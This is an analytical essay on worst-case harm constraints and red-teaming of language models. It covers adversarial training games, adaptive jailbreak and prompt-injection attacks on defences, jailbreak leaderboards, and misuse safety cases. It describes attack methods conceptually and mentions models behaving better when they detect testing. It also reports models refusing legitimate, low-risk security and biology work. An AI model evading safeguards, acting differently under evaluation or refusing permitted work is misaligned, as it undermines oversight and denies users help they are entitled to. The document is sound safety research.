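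In the theoretical version of the game, the attacker picks a distribution ν over prompts and the defender picks a policy π. Each response gets a score between −1 and 1, with harmful responses below zero and a plain refusal at zero. The game is zero-sum, so the attacker loses whatever the defender gains. At a Nash equilibrium, neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy.

Let S(x) be the defender's average score at prompt x and v its average score at equilibrium. The proof, sketched earlier, has two steps.

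1. The defender could refuse everything and score 0. At equilibrium no change helps it, so v ≥ 0.
2. The attacker could send prompt x every time, and the defender would then average S(x). At equilibrium no change helps the attacker, so S(x) ≥ v.

Together these give S(x) ≥ v ≥ 0 for every prompt x, including prompts that the attacker never sends. This is a much broader conclusion than one about the average over D, and it holds only if the attacker can send any prompt.

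The conclusion still concerns the average score at each prompt, so good responses can make up for harmful ones. Suppose there are two prompts, A and B. At A, the defender gives its best possible response, a refusal, which scores 0. At B, it gives an excellent response (+1) 60% of the time and a harmful one (−1) 40% of the time, for an average of 0.2. The attacker sends A because the defender scores less there. The defender's behaviour at B then doesn't affect its score, so neither side has a reason to change, and this is a Nash equilibrium. The defender would still respond harmfully to B 40% of the time.

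### When the game isn't zero-sum

The second step of the proof also requires the attacker's gain to equal the defender's loss. In practice, the attacker's reward usually includes other terms. Self-RedTeam rewards the attacker for following a set output format and for keeping the intent of the original request, and MAGIC, by Wen and colleagues, also includes a format reward.

Such extra terms can keep a violating prompt out of the game. Suppose the defender responds harmfully to prompt x, which would earn the attacker 1 point, but x also breaks the format rules, which carries a 2-point penalty. Sending x would lose the attacker a point overall, so it sends something else. The defender never receives x in the game, so fixing its response would not raise its payoff. This is a Nash equilibrium, but a real attacker, who faces no format penalty, could send x and succeed.

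Wen and colleagues therefore use a stronger condition, subgame perfection. The defender must respond as well as possible to every prompt, whether or not the attacker would ever send it. A refusal always scores higher than an unsafe response, so every response the defender might give is safe, at every prompt. This rules out both examples, whatever the attacker's goals are. (Plain sampling can only approach such a policy.)

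This proof does not involve the attacker. The theorem accurately describes a perfect defender, but it does not show whether training against an attacker produces one.

In MAGIC, a safe response adds h to the reward, and a wrong decision about whether to refuse subtracts f. Refusing a harmless request therefore scores h − f, and giving a harmful answer to one scores f − h. The theorem requires the refusal to score at least zero, and it counts a response as safe if its score isn't negative. Both conditions make sense only if h is larger than f.

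### How far from equilibrium?

Both papers acknowledge that training won't reach an exact equilibrium. Wen and colleagues call computing one "generally intractable" for large language models. That needn't be fatal, because an approximate equilibrium in the zero-sum game gives an approximate guarantee. Suppose that neither side could gain more than ε by changing its strategy. Refusing everything would score 0, so v is at least −ε. Sending x every time would lower the defender's score by at most ε, so

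S(x) ≥ v − ε ≥ −2ε for every prompt x.

Suppose also that harmful responses score −1 and no other response to x scores above zero, as might be true of a plainly dangerous request. Then g(x) ≤ 2ε. Showing that ε is at most 0.025 would be enough to meet a limit of τ = 0.05 at such prompts.

But the attacker's possible gain is

v − (the lowest S(x) over all prompts),

and calculating that requires the worst prompt in X. Showing that training has come close to equilibrium therefore requires the same search as checking the worst-case constraint directly. A trained attacker provides evidence in one direction only. If it finds a prompt that lowers the defender's score by 0.3, ε is at least 0.3. If it finds nothing, ε may be small, or the attacker may be weak.

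The altered model behaves perfectly except at one string x*. If the attacker never produces x*, the defender's score stops changing, the attacker stops improving, and the training curves look exactly like convergence. Wen and colleagues tested attackers and defenders from different stages of training against each other on 320 harmful requests, and concluded that the game gradually settles into an equilibrium. Their data show that this attacker, trained in this way, stopped finding better attacks, but they can't rule out that better attacks exist.

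### What the attacker adds in practice

Training against an attacker makes models harder to jailbreak, even with methods not used in training. Wen and colleagues attacked three versions of Qwen2.5-7B with several automated methods and had GPT-4o judge the responses. The last row comes from a separate multi-turn test, which counts an attack as successful if any of ten strategies works.

| Attack | Original model | Self-RedTeam | MAGIC |
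|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain harmful requests) | 25.6% | 19.4% | 13.4% |
| GCG | 43.9% | 22.5% | 11.3% |
| PAIR | 44.4% | 31.9% | 25.3% |
| TAP | 63.8% | 40.0% | 35.6% |
| AutoDAN | 47.8% | 30.3% | 24.4% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 75.0% | 66.9% | 54.7% |
| Multi-turn conversation | 94.9% | 89.9% | 85.4% |

Attack success fell in every row, most sharply for MAGIC against GCG, by about three quarters. A defender at equilibrium would have rates close to zero, so both defenders are still far from equilibrium. The gains are smallest against the strongest attacks. They are also smaller than on WildGuardTest, where MAGIC's attack success rate fell from 36.5% to 2.3%. The model that judged that test also supplied the training rewards, which may explain part of the difference.

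Larger models improved too. Self-RedTeam cut the success rate of WildJailbreak's adversarial prompts on Qwen2.5-14B from 74.2% to 37.2%. When the researchers trained the same model only on a fixed set of attacks, the rate was 50.5%. That version became almost perfectly harmless on its training attacks but did worse on unfamiliar ones.

Attackers can fail in a similar way. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a defender that didn't change, 86.3% of its attacks used the same tactic, even when the original requests were very different. If a defender then learned to resist that attacker, its developer might think it was robust when it had only learned to resist one tactic. Training both sides together kept the attacks more varied, and no tactic accounted for more than 30% of them. Still, by a measure of how evenly the attacks were spread, they were only as varied as if they had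 used 4.6 of the 35 tactics in the classification equally often.

An adapting attacker may not always make the defender safer. Wen and colleagues trained one defender against a frozen attacker and another against an attacker that kept learning. On WildJailbreak's harmful prompts, attacks succeeded 12.7% of the time against the first defender and 19.8% against the second. The adapting attacker mainly helped by reducing refusals of harmless requests. The second defender answered 94.5% of the harmless questions in XSTest, a test for excessive refusal, compared with 81.2% for the first.

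## What does a red-teaming result establish?

A red team can show that a model fails the worst-case constraint by finding one violating prompt. If it finds none, the model may still fail, and the strength of the evidence depends on how good the search was. Several published defences looked nearly perfect until someone tried stronger attacks.

### When the search succeeds

The worst prompt a red team finds gives its best lower bound on sup g(x). The team measures g(x) at that prompt by sampling responses. If 30 out of 100 are harmful, then g(x) is at least 22% with 95% confidence, and the constraint fails at τ = 0.05.

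The estimate is biased upwards if the team uses the same responses to pick the prompt and to measure its rate of harmful responses. Suppose they try 1,000 prompts with ten responses each, and every prompt has g(x) = 0.05, exactly at the limit. By chance, about a dozen prompts will give three or more harmful responses out of ten and look like clear violations. Estimating g(x) from fresh responses to those prompts removes the bias.

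### When the search fails

A failed search puts no upper bound on sup g(x), but it can still be evidence, and Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses Bayes' rule to calculate how much. Let q₁ be the probability that a search succeeds against an unsafe model, and q₀ the probability that it succeeds against an acceptable one. A failure multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by

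(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀).

With q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.1, a failed search lowers the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of nine. If testers instead used a fixed list of prompts, and an unsafe model failed on one prompt in 1,000 and an acceptable model on one in 2,000, they would need about 4,400 clean results to learn as much. If q₁ stayed at 0.9 but q₀ were 0.85, a failed search would lower the odds by only a third, because the search usually succeeds against both kinds of model.

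Kaur's "acceptable" model may have some violating prompts, but a model that meets the worst-case constraint has none. So unless a judge raises a false alarm, q₀ is zero for this constraint and the factor is 1 − q₁. Suppose a developer thinks there is an even chance that a violating prompt exists. If the search finds a violating prompt 90% of the time when one exists, then finding none lowers that chance to 9%.

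A red-teaming search that finds no violating prompts is good evidence against easy jailbreaks but almost no evidence against very obscure ones. If a model fails only on a single arbitrary string, the search has practically no chance of finding it, so we would expect the same result whether or not the string exists.

Testers can estimate q₁ with a positive control, by running the same search on a model they know is unsafe. According to Kaur, developers routinely build such models but almost never report how often their searches succeed against them. The estimate may be too high if the model under test detects that it is being tested and behaves better than usual.

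Kaur also warns against counting the prompts in an adaptive search as separate trials. If an expert sends a hundred prompts and chooses each one based on the last answer, the whole search is one trial, so the rule of three doesn't apply to the hundred prompts. A second trial requires starting again with a different tester or random seed.

### What a search covers

A search's coverage depends on who searched, what access they had, and what strategies and resources they used. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise states that the red team's makeup, its instructions, the number of attack rounds and the available tools can significantly change the outcome. It also cautions that finding no risks doesn't imply the risks are low.

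*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three levels of access. An attacker may have the model's weights and internal states, see only the probabilities the model gives to possible outputs, or see only the final text. Ordinary users of a closed model usually see only the final text.

Official testers sometimes get much more access than outsiders. When the AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body, tested OpenAI's biological safeguards, OpenAI gave it unreleased safeguard prototypes, versions of the model with some guardrails removed, and the reasoning of its internal safety monitors. OpenAI also turned off selected protections so that AISI could test the others separately. If testers with this much help fail to find an attack, that is stronger evidence that the safeguards are robust than an outsider's failure would be. However, an attack that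 works with a protection turned off may not work on the deployed system.

The effort put into red-teaming also varies enormously. For its model GPT-5.6, OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on one A100 GPU, or about 80 years, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, which are techniques that work across a whole range of harmful requests. Some outside testers say in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that they now get days with a model before its release instead of weeks.

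### Fixed tests and adaptive attackers

A fixed test replays attacks written without reference to the defence, while an adaptive attacker studies how the defence responds and changes the attack. Nasr and colleagues re-tested 12 published defences with adaptive attackers, and most failed in more than 90% of attempts. In the original evaluations, the reported attack success rates were near zero for most of the 12.

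Some of the defences were against jailbreaks and others against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or other data that the model reads while working for someone else. The attacker controls only part of x, so the supremum covers fewer prompts than it does for jailbreaks, but the defences still failed. Against two of them, fixed attacks on a standard benchmark had success rates as low as 1%, while an automated adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time. In a competition with over 500 participants, human attackers produced 265 successful attacks against one of these two defences and 178 against the other.

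Nasr and colleagues checked the successful attacks by hand, so a faulty judge doesn't explain the results. They wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, rather than how much computation that took, so they picked a promising attack for each one and allowed large computing budgets. Since they tested each defence alone, their figures don't predict how a deployed system with several layers would perform. The figures do show that the original near-zero rates badly underestimated the worst case.

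He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, found a smaller gap when they compared the most successful fixed attack with the most successful adaptive attack on each of several prompt-injection defences. On a small Qwen model, the average success rate rose from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones. Over two models, the average rise was 15.8 percentage points. Some of the rise probably comes from how the cases were chosen, because the fixed attacks ran on 420 cases and the adaptive ones on 40 that the researchers had selected as vulnerable.

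He and colleagues also built a defence, which trains the model to check whether each action follows from the user's request. Six adaptive attacks each succeeded against it less than 10% of the time, and their average success rates on the two models were 2.92% and 3.75%. If each attack ran on 40 cases, those averages amount to 7 and 9 successes out of 240. This is a big improvement on the older defences. But most of the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had also looked strong when their own inventors chose the attacks, so it would be good to see an independent team try to break this one.

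A search can also fail for reasons that have little to do with the defence. *RAISED* (Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues, 2026) trained models to behave the same way whether or not their data contained injected instructions. On a Gemma model, this cut the success rate of fixed attacks on one benchmark from 39.5% to 1.0%. The paper then tested an automated adaptive attacker, which learns from a reward it receives when an attack works. Against most combinations of model and defence, the reward stayed at exactly zero, so it didn't distinguish better attacks from worse ones.

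Dhouib and colleagues wrote that "a failed optimization run is not evidence of adaptive robustness" and limited their claims to fixed attacks. Their data suggest that this was the right decision. Fixed attacks had succeeded at least occasionally against every combination in their main benchmark, so the adaptive attacker had failed its positive control, in Kaur's terms, and was probably missing existing weaknesses.

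### Deployed models

By December 2025, the AI Security Institute (AISI) had found universal jailbreaks in every system whose safeguards it had tested, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. But the jailbreaks were getting harder to find. For biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended subjects, an expert needed about 40 times as long to break one leading model as another released six months earlier. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by an AISI researcher, reports that the time needed rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours for some models.

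The improvement was uneven. Davies puts the time needed at about five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. The time also varied by developer, from about half an hour for some companies' latest models to about five hours for others. A worst-case constraint covers every kind of harmful request in the cost model, so the least protected kind determines whether an AI model meets it. But these tests measure whether the model complies, and the AI Security Institute notes that a compliant answer may be inaccurate or useless to a novice.

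In July 2026 the non-profit FAR.AI tested four leading models under the same conditions. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes a toolkit of 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, which can be combined in more than 10^8 ways. The researchers tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 that an experienced red-teamer put together. They called a combination a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five domains, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks.

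| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert combinations | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

The table shows how much the results depend on the searcher. On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's combinations were universal jailbreaks, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 46% and 1.8%. Both searches used the same building blocks, and neither adapted to the model's responses.

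For the two models where the random search found no universal jailbreaks, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that at most 0.3% of random draws from the toolkit's combinations are universal jailbreaks. If all 10^8 combinations were equally likely to be drawn, up to 300,000 of them could still be universal jailbreaks. The cost estimate of over $14,000 is a lower bound for an attacker who uses this random search.

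"Held" is also a much weaker claim than "met the constraint". If a combination works reliably on half the requests in a domain, each of those requests becomes a violating prompt, but the combination doesn't count as a universal jailbreak. The automated judges make the test even easier to pass. In a check of 600 responses against human labels, they missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the other responses. At those rates, a combination that worked on 90% of requests would score about 69%, below the 75% cut-off.

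Timm and colleagues didn't test attacks that adapt to the model, though they describe these as particularly effective against the most robust targets. They had also tested an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.5, and found no universal jailbreaks. But The Decoder reports that AISI developed one in six hours that worked on every malicious cyber request in its test. Both results could be correct, because OpenAI updated the safeguards after AISI's test and the teams may have attacked different versions. A configuration problem prevented AISI from confirming that the updates worked.

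Much the same happened with GPT-5.6. Penligent's *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, a security company's summary of OpenAI's safety documentation, reports that AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some of them within hours. OpenAI reproduced and blocked the ones AISI reported. FAR.AI's failure to break GPT-5.6 Sol may mean that those fixes worked, or that FAR.AI's search was too weak to find the remaining jailbreaks.

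More recent models do better on their developers' own tests. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. So GPT-5.6 Sol, which FAR.AI couldn't break, failed to refuse about four in ten of OpenAI's test requests. These tests seem to measure only the model's own refusals, and separate filters may catch many of the requests the model doesn't refuse.

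Sometimes people disagree about whether an attack succeeded. Shortly after Claude Fable 5 came out in June 2026, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken it, but according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic said this wasn't a real jailbreak. Whether an attack counts as a jailbreak depends on the cost model and threshold, which public claims rarely specify. For the later Fable 5.1, Anthropic wrote that it had "not found evidence of a critical severity jailbreak". That wording is accurate for a search that found no such jailbreak, but it leaves open whether anyone had found less severe jailbreaks.

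### Claims with a budget

A failed search supports a claim of the form "searcher S found no violating prompt within budget B", where S includes the searcher's access and strategies. The claim stays true even if someone else finds a violating prompt the next day. It is much weaker than a certificate, but it helps compare systems and estimate the resources an attack would require.

Comparisons work best when every system is tested with the same search and the same definition of success, as in FAR.AI's tests. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) examines when attack success rates measure a system's safety. The number of attempts alone can change the rate substantially. If an attack works 1% of the time on each try, it has a 63% chance of working at least once in 100 tries, so two equally strong systems would have success rates of 1% and 63% if one developer allowed a single try and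 the other allowed 100.

A ranking may also depend on the kind of attacker. In He and colleagues' tests, adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50% of the time against some of the defences that did best against fixed attacks. In FAR.AI's tests, random and expert searches gave mostly the same picture of where Grok and Gemini were weakest, with a correlation of 0.93 across models and domains. But both searches drew on the same toolkit, so an attacker with different methods might still produce a different ranking.

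A successful search also puts an upper limit on the cost of the cheapest attack. If random search can break Grok 4.5 for about $58, nobody needs to pay more than that. But a failed search doesn't put a lower limit on the cost. The $14,000 figure applies to random search with one toolkit, and a skilled person might find an attack for less. AISI needed six hours of an expert's time for GPT-5.5, which would cost well under $14,000 at most rates of pay.

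*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, explains that its dollar figures measure how hard an attack is to find and aren't market prices. They also cover only the first discovery. Someone who finds a universal jailbreak can post it online, and everyone else can then use it for almost nothing until the developer blocks it. Making attacks hard to find therefore protects a system best when the developer notices and blocks new ones quickly.

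Developers also have to repeat the search whenever they change the model or its safeguards. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI re-ran jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing and then searched again with its newest automated attackers. The re-runs check whether known attacks still work, but only the searches can find new violating prompts.

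## Should harm constraints be worst-case at all?

Nobody can yet prove that an open-ended model has no violating prompt, and a search that finds none doesn't rule one out. Developers could look for better proofs or accept a weaker limit on harm. The wiser choice depends on how much damage a single violating prompt can do.

### Why one prompt can matter so much

An attacker needs only one prompt that works, and can share it with others. Suppose a jailbreak has a one-in-a-trillion chance of appearing in an ordinary query. If someone posts it online and 1,000 of the next billion queries use it, it has become a million times as common, and the developer's earlier measurement of average harm is out of date. A worst-case constraint avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on how often each prompt is used.

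A limit on the average cost score can also treat a catastrophic answer as equal to a handful of unpleasant ones. The average could account for catastrophes if scores were proportional to real damage, since an answer that helped to start an epidemic might then score a billion times higher than a rude one. But cost models are trained mostly on people's comparisons of responses, and their scores don't differ by factors of a billion. A cap at every prompt removes the need to decide how many rude answers equal one epidemic.

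### What the supremum leaves out

If a model always answers harmfully on the prompts where it fails, sup g(x) is 1 whether it gives weapons instructions to anyone who asks or fails only on a single arbitrary string. A developer who fixes every jailbreak that anyone could plausibly find, and misses only that string, has made the model far safer without changing the supremum.

The constraint also does not account for what attackers could do without the model, which became the main point of dispute over Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Amazon researchers had found a way to make the model identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Amazon alerted officials on 11 June, two days after the release. By the next night, the government had imposed export controls and users had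 lost access.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model Anthropic tested could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion. But Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read Amazon's report, told Axios that the researchers had asked questions ordinary defenders would ask. A source familiar with the government's thinking blamed Anthropic for dismissing the problem as isolated instead of fixing it or pausing access. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic trained a filter that blocks the technique over 99% of the time but also flags more harmless coding requests.

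Anthropic has since drafted a severity scale for cyber jailbreaks. It grades how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily someone can find the jailbreak. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools gets the lowest rating, whatever its other grades. For example, a jailbreak that let a model discover Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software, would have rated as severe in December 2021 if no other tool could find the flaw. Today it would get the lowest rating, because every scanner detects the flaw.

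This seems a better measure of danger than g(x) alone, but if each developer excuses a jailbreak because rival models have the same one, nobody has a reason to fix it.

### Requests that attackers and defenders share

Suppose 10,000 people send the same request, and one of them is an attacker. The prompt is the same each time, so the model has to treat them all alike. If helping each of the others is worth one unit, refusing makes sense only if the attacker would do more than 9,999 units of damage. The damage could easily be that large for a pathogen, but probably isn't for a demonstration of a well-known bug. Under a worst-case constraint, if the cost model scores the answer well above τ, the model must refuse nearly everyone, regardless of how much the other 9,999 people would benefit.

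*CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) measured how well current models handle such requests in computer security. For each of 430 vulnerable programs, the researchers asked models to explain a flaw, to write a proof of concept (a minimal demonstration that the flaw is real), and to write a working exploit. Security experts graded each proof of concept from 1 to 4 by how much it would help an attacker. The researchers counted explanations and proofs of concept graded 1 or 2 as safe, and everything else as risky.

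Five of the seven closed models refused every risky request, but they also refused between 28% and 62% of the safe ones, including all 157 low-risk proofs of concept. Claude Opus 4.8 refused more of the low-risk proofs of concept (93.0%) than the high-risk ones (75.8%). The three open-weight models rarely refused, and they succeeded at 59% to 64% of the risky tasks that the researchers could check. People also find it hard to draw the line between safe and risky, and in about one in six comparisons, two experts put the same proof of concept on opposite sides of it.

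Refusals of biology questions vary even more. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) contains 47 sets of three protein-design prompts. The prompts in each set share a task but have targets from three risk tiers: a human protein, one from a dangerous pathogen, and one with recognised potential for misuse. Across 19 models, refusal rates ran from under 1% to about 95%. Grok 4.20 ranked only seventh by refusal rate but separated the tiers best, refusing prompts in the riskiest tier 78.7 percentage points more often than those in the benign one. Even the riskiest prompts described legitimate research, so refusing them wasn't clearly right.

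Away from such subjects, wrongful refusals have become rare on older tests. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports rates of 0.4% to 2.8% on XSTest, but 15.2% to 45.2% on FalseReject, a newer and harder set of harmless prompts. Similarly, Anthropic said at launch that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. But *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that the model's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93.18% to 55.56% when testers counted refusals as failures.

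These figures are only indirect evidence about worst-case constraints, since the companies didn't train their models under a formal one. The closest link is Anthropic's explanation that it sets its filters to block some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through. It made this "safety margin" larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

Better filters can recover some of the lost helpfulness. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the model launched with almost all biology queries blocked. An August update cut the number of biology queries diverted to a weaker model by about 85%, and Anthropic says the new filter still generally catches harmful and dual-use research requests. Much of the original over-refusal therefore came from a crude filter.

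Fable 5 still won't help with virology, toxicology or molecular design, but Anthropic plans to give trusted researchers access in these areas. Checking who is asking gives the system information that isn't in the prompt, so it can help most of the 9,999 without helping the attacker.

### Four limits between the average and the worst case

Several constraints are stricter than a limit on the average but weaker than a limit on the supremum. To compare them, suppose a model always gives the same response to the same prompt, costs run from 0 to 10, and τ is 2. Each prompt's price is what an attacker would have to spend to find it.

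| Prompt | Share of queries under D | Cost before fine-tuning | Cost after fine-tuning | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday question | 90% | 0 | 0 | $0 |
| Borderline question | 6% | 2 | 1 | $0 |
| Plain harmful request | 3.9% | 6 | 1 | $0 |
| Role-play jailbreak | 0.1% | 9 | 8 | $500 |
| Obscure string | 0% | 10 | 10 | $1 billion |

After fine-tuning, the average cost is 0.107, so the expectation constraint holds easily. The supremum is 10, so the worst-case constraint fails.

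A limit on the violation rate requires

P(g(x) > τ) ≤ δ, for x drawn from D.

The rate here is 0.1%, which is acceptable if δ is 1%. But the rate would be the same if the jailbreak's cost were 3 or 10, so this limit doesn't depend on how bad the violations are.

Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, does take account of severity. Let Q(q) be the cost that a share q of queries stay at or below. The average over the worst share a of queries is then

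CVaR = (1/a) ∫ Q(q) dq, integrating from 1 − a to 1,

and the constraint is CVaR ≤ τ. The worst 1% of queries consists of the jailbreak (0.1%, cost 8) and other queries with cost 1 (0.9%), so CVaR is (0.1 × 8 + 0.9 × 1)/1 = 1.7, within the limit. For the worst 0.1% it is 8, and the constraint fails. At a = 100% CVaR is the ordinary average, and as a shrinks it approaches the essential supremum under D.

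CVaR also equals the highest average that an opponent could reach by reweighting D without making any prompt more than 1/a times as likely. A limit on the worst 1% therefore covers any change in usage that makes no prompt more than 100 times as likely. It doesn't cover an attacker who sends only the jailbreak, because that makes the jailbreak a thousand times as likely. No value of a covers the obscure string, because its share of D is zero.

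Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance, or RAD, the method that Chittepu and colleagues propose in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, compares the fine-tuned model with the reference policy. First-order stochastic dominance requires

Q_π(q) ≤ Q_ref(q) for every q,

where Q_π and Q_ref describe the costs of the fine-tuned model and the reference policy. It holds in the example, since no cost rose. But the jailbreak still costs 8, which counts as an improvement only because the reference policy was worse.

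RAD doesn't impose dominance directly. It requires

∫ max(Q_ref(q) − Q_π(q), 0) dq ≥ κ,

which adds up the improvements and ignores any costs that rose. In the example the total is 0.06 × 1 + 0.039 × 5 + 0.001 × 1 = 0.256, enough for a κ of 0.2. If fine-tuning had instead raised the jailbreak's cost to 10, dominance would fail, but the total would still be 0.255. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that this quantity doesn't certify dominance by itself.

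They can also give more weight to the worst responses. On a small Qwen model, a version with CVaR weights gave safe responses 97% of the time, compared with 93% for Safe RLHF, as scored by the cost model used in training. On HarmBench requests, which were not used in training, GPT-4o-mini judged the CVaR version less harmful in 28.6% of comparisons and Safe RLHF less harmful in 24.9%, with the rest tied. That gap is smaller than the variation between training runs, so the gain on D may not carry over to attacks.

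A limit on harm within an attacker's budget B drops D altogether. If k(x) is the lowest price at which anyone could find prompt x, it requires

sup g(x) ≤ τ, over prompts with k(x) ≤ B.

With a budget of $100, the worst prompt an attacker can afford has a harm score of 1, so the model passes. With $1,000, the attacker can afford the jailbreak, and the model fails. The obscure string doesn't matter until someone can spend a billion dollars. If an attacker posts the jailbreak online, its price falls to zero and the model fails at every budget.

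Samples can verify the first two of these limits, provided that future queries come from D. The rule of three covers the violation rate. For CVaR, costs need a known maximum M. If N sampled queries all have cost at most t, then with 95% confidence at most a share 3/N of queries cost more, and so

CVaR ≤ t + (M − t) · 3/(aN).

With M = 10, t = 1 and a = 1%, a run of 2,700 such queries is enough to show that CVaR is at most 2.

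Samples can establish dominance only approximately. With 10,000 responses from each model, under a standard statistical bound, the measured share of responses below any given cost could be off by up to about 1.5 percentage points, which is 15 times the jailbreak's share of queries.

Sampling prompts can't verify the budget limit, because k(x) depends on the best search anyone might run. A developer could sample attackers instead. If 60 people drawn at random from some population each search independently with budget B, and all fail, then with 95% confidence at most about 5% of that population would succeed. This result doesn't bound what the best attacker in the population could achieve.

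### Limiting harm after a jailbreak works

All of these constraints treat the harm as done once the model responds, but a serious attack may need many responses. In its May 2025 report on its ASL-3 safeguards, Anthropic expected people seeking weapons to need dozens of queries over weeks or months. That gives a developer time to notice them and intervene.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) describes a hypothetical developer who uses this time. The developer checks users' identities, filters prompts and responses, bans accounts that keep sending suspicious requests, and pays people who report jailbreaks. Every 24 hours, it retrains the model and the filters on newly discovered attacks.

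Bans can make even an unreliable safeguard useful. Suppose a jailbreak gets past the filters 1% of the time, and the developer bans an account after five blocked attempts. An attacker then needs about 100 attempts and 20 accounts for each answer. A project that needs 60 answers would use up about 1,200 accounts. Without bans, a simple script could make the same 6,000 attempts from one account.

If a jailbreak defeats the safeguards altogether, the developer has a month to fix them or restrict access. Clymer and colleagues simulated a sudden universal jailbreak and found that annual risk took three months to pass the acceptable level, because attackers still had to carry out their projects. This estimate depends on the example's parameters, so a real developer would have to repeat the calculation for each kind of harm.

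### From red-team hours to expected harm

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In Clymer and colleagues' safety case, red-teamers try to get answers to a representative set of harmful requests. The developer records how many requests each red-teamer completes over time, and adds time for the accounts they would have lost to bans. The resulting curves give E(r), the time needed to get r requests past the safeguards.

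The developer then estimates annual harm as

R = a · H · ∫ p(t) f(t) dt.

Here a is the number of attempts per year and H is the expected damage if one succeeds. The function f describes how long attackers are willing to spend, and p(t) is the chance of success after time t. If an attacker makes Q requests a day, r requests take r/Q days without safeguards and r/Q + E(r) days with them. The safeguards therefore delay each level of success:

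p_with(r/Q + E(r)) = p_without(r/Q).

For example, suppose that 20 people a year attempt an attack, that anyone who completes the preparation has a 1% chance of success, and that a successful attack would kill 10,000 people. With an unprotected model, the preparation takes 60 requests, or 30 days at two a day. Red-teamers need 90 days more than that to get 60 requests past the safeguards.

| What the attacker can use | Days needed | Attackers who persist that long | Expected deaths per year |
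|---|---|---|---|
| No AI model | 150 | 3% | 60 |
| Unprotected model | 30 | 40% | 800 |
| Protected model | 120 | 5% | 100 |

The unprotected model adds 740 expected deaths a year and the protected one adds 40. The developer compares the 40 with the level it has declared acceptable. This is again an expectation constraint, but the average is over attackers' attempts rather than prompts from D. A free universal jailbreak would reduce E(r) to almost nothing and raise the protected model's figure towards 740.

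The result is sensitive to guessed inputs. If 10% of attackers would persist for 120 days instead of 5%, the protected model adds 140 deaths, more than three times as many as at 5%. Clymer and colleagues call their analysis "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters", and much of their evidence is expert judgement.

They list six assumptions behind the formula and accept that some are false, but argue that developers can make all of them conservative. One is that attempts are independent, which is doubtful if attackers share jailbreaks. Another is that attackers send the same requests, in the same order, as they would to an unprotected model. A clever attacker might instead break the project into questions that look harmless, and the red team's curves would then overestimate how long the attacker needs.

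The red team must also be more skilled than the attackers it stands in for, and at least as well resourced. Clymer and colleagues consider novices with less than $30,000, so their estimate leaves out state weapons programmes. The model must also behave in tests as it does in deployment. Clymer and colleagues defend this assumption partly by arguing that the models of the time couldn't fake good behaviour reliably enough to get through safety testing. Developers would have to show this again for each new model.

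Clymer and colleagues also say that this kind of safety case is hard to make when a small number of requests could cause significant harm. If one answer could do the damage within hours, bans and patches would come too late, so every prompt an attacker could find would have to fail the first time.
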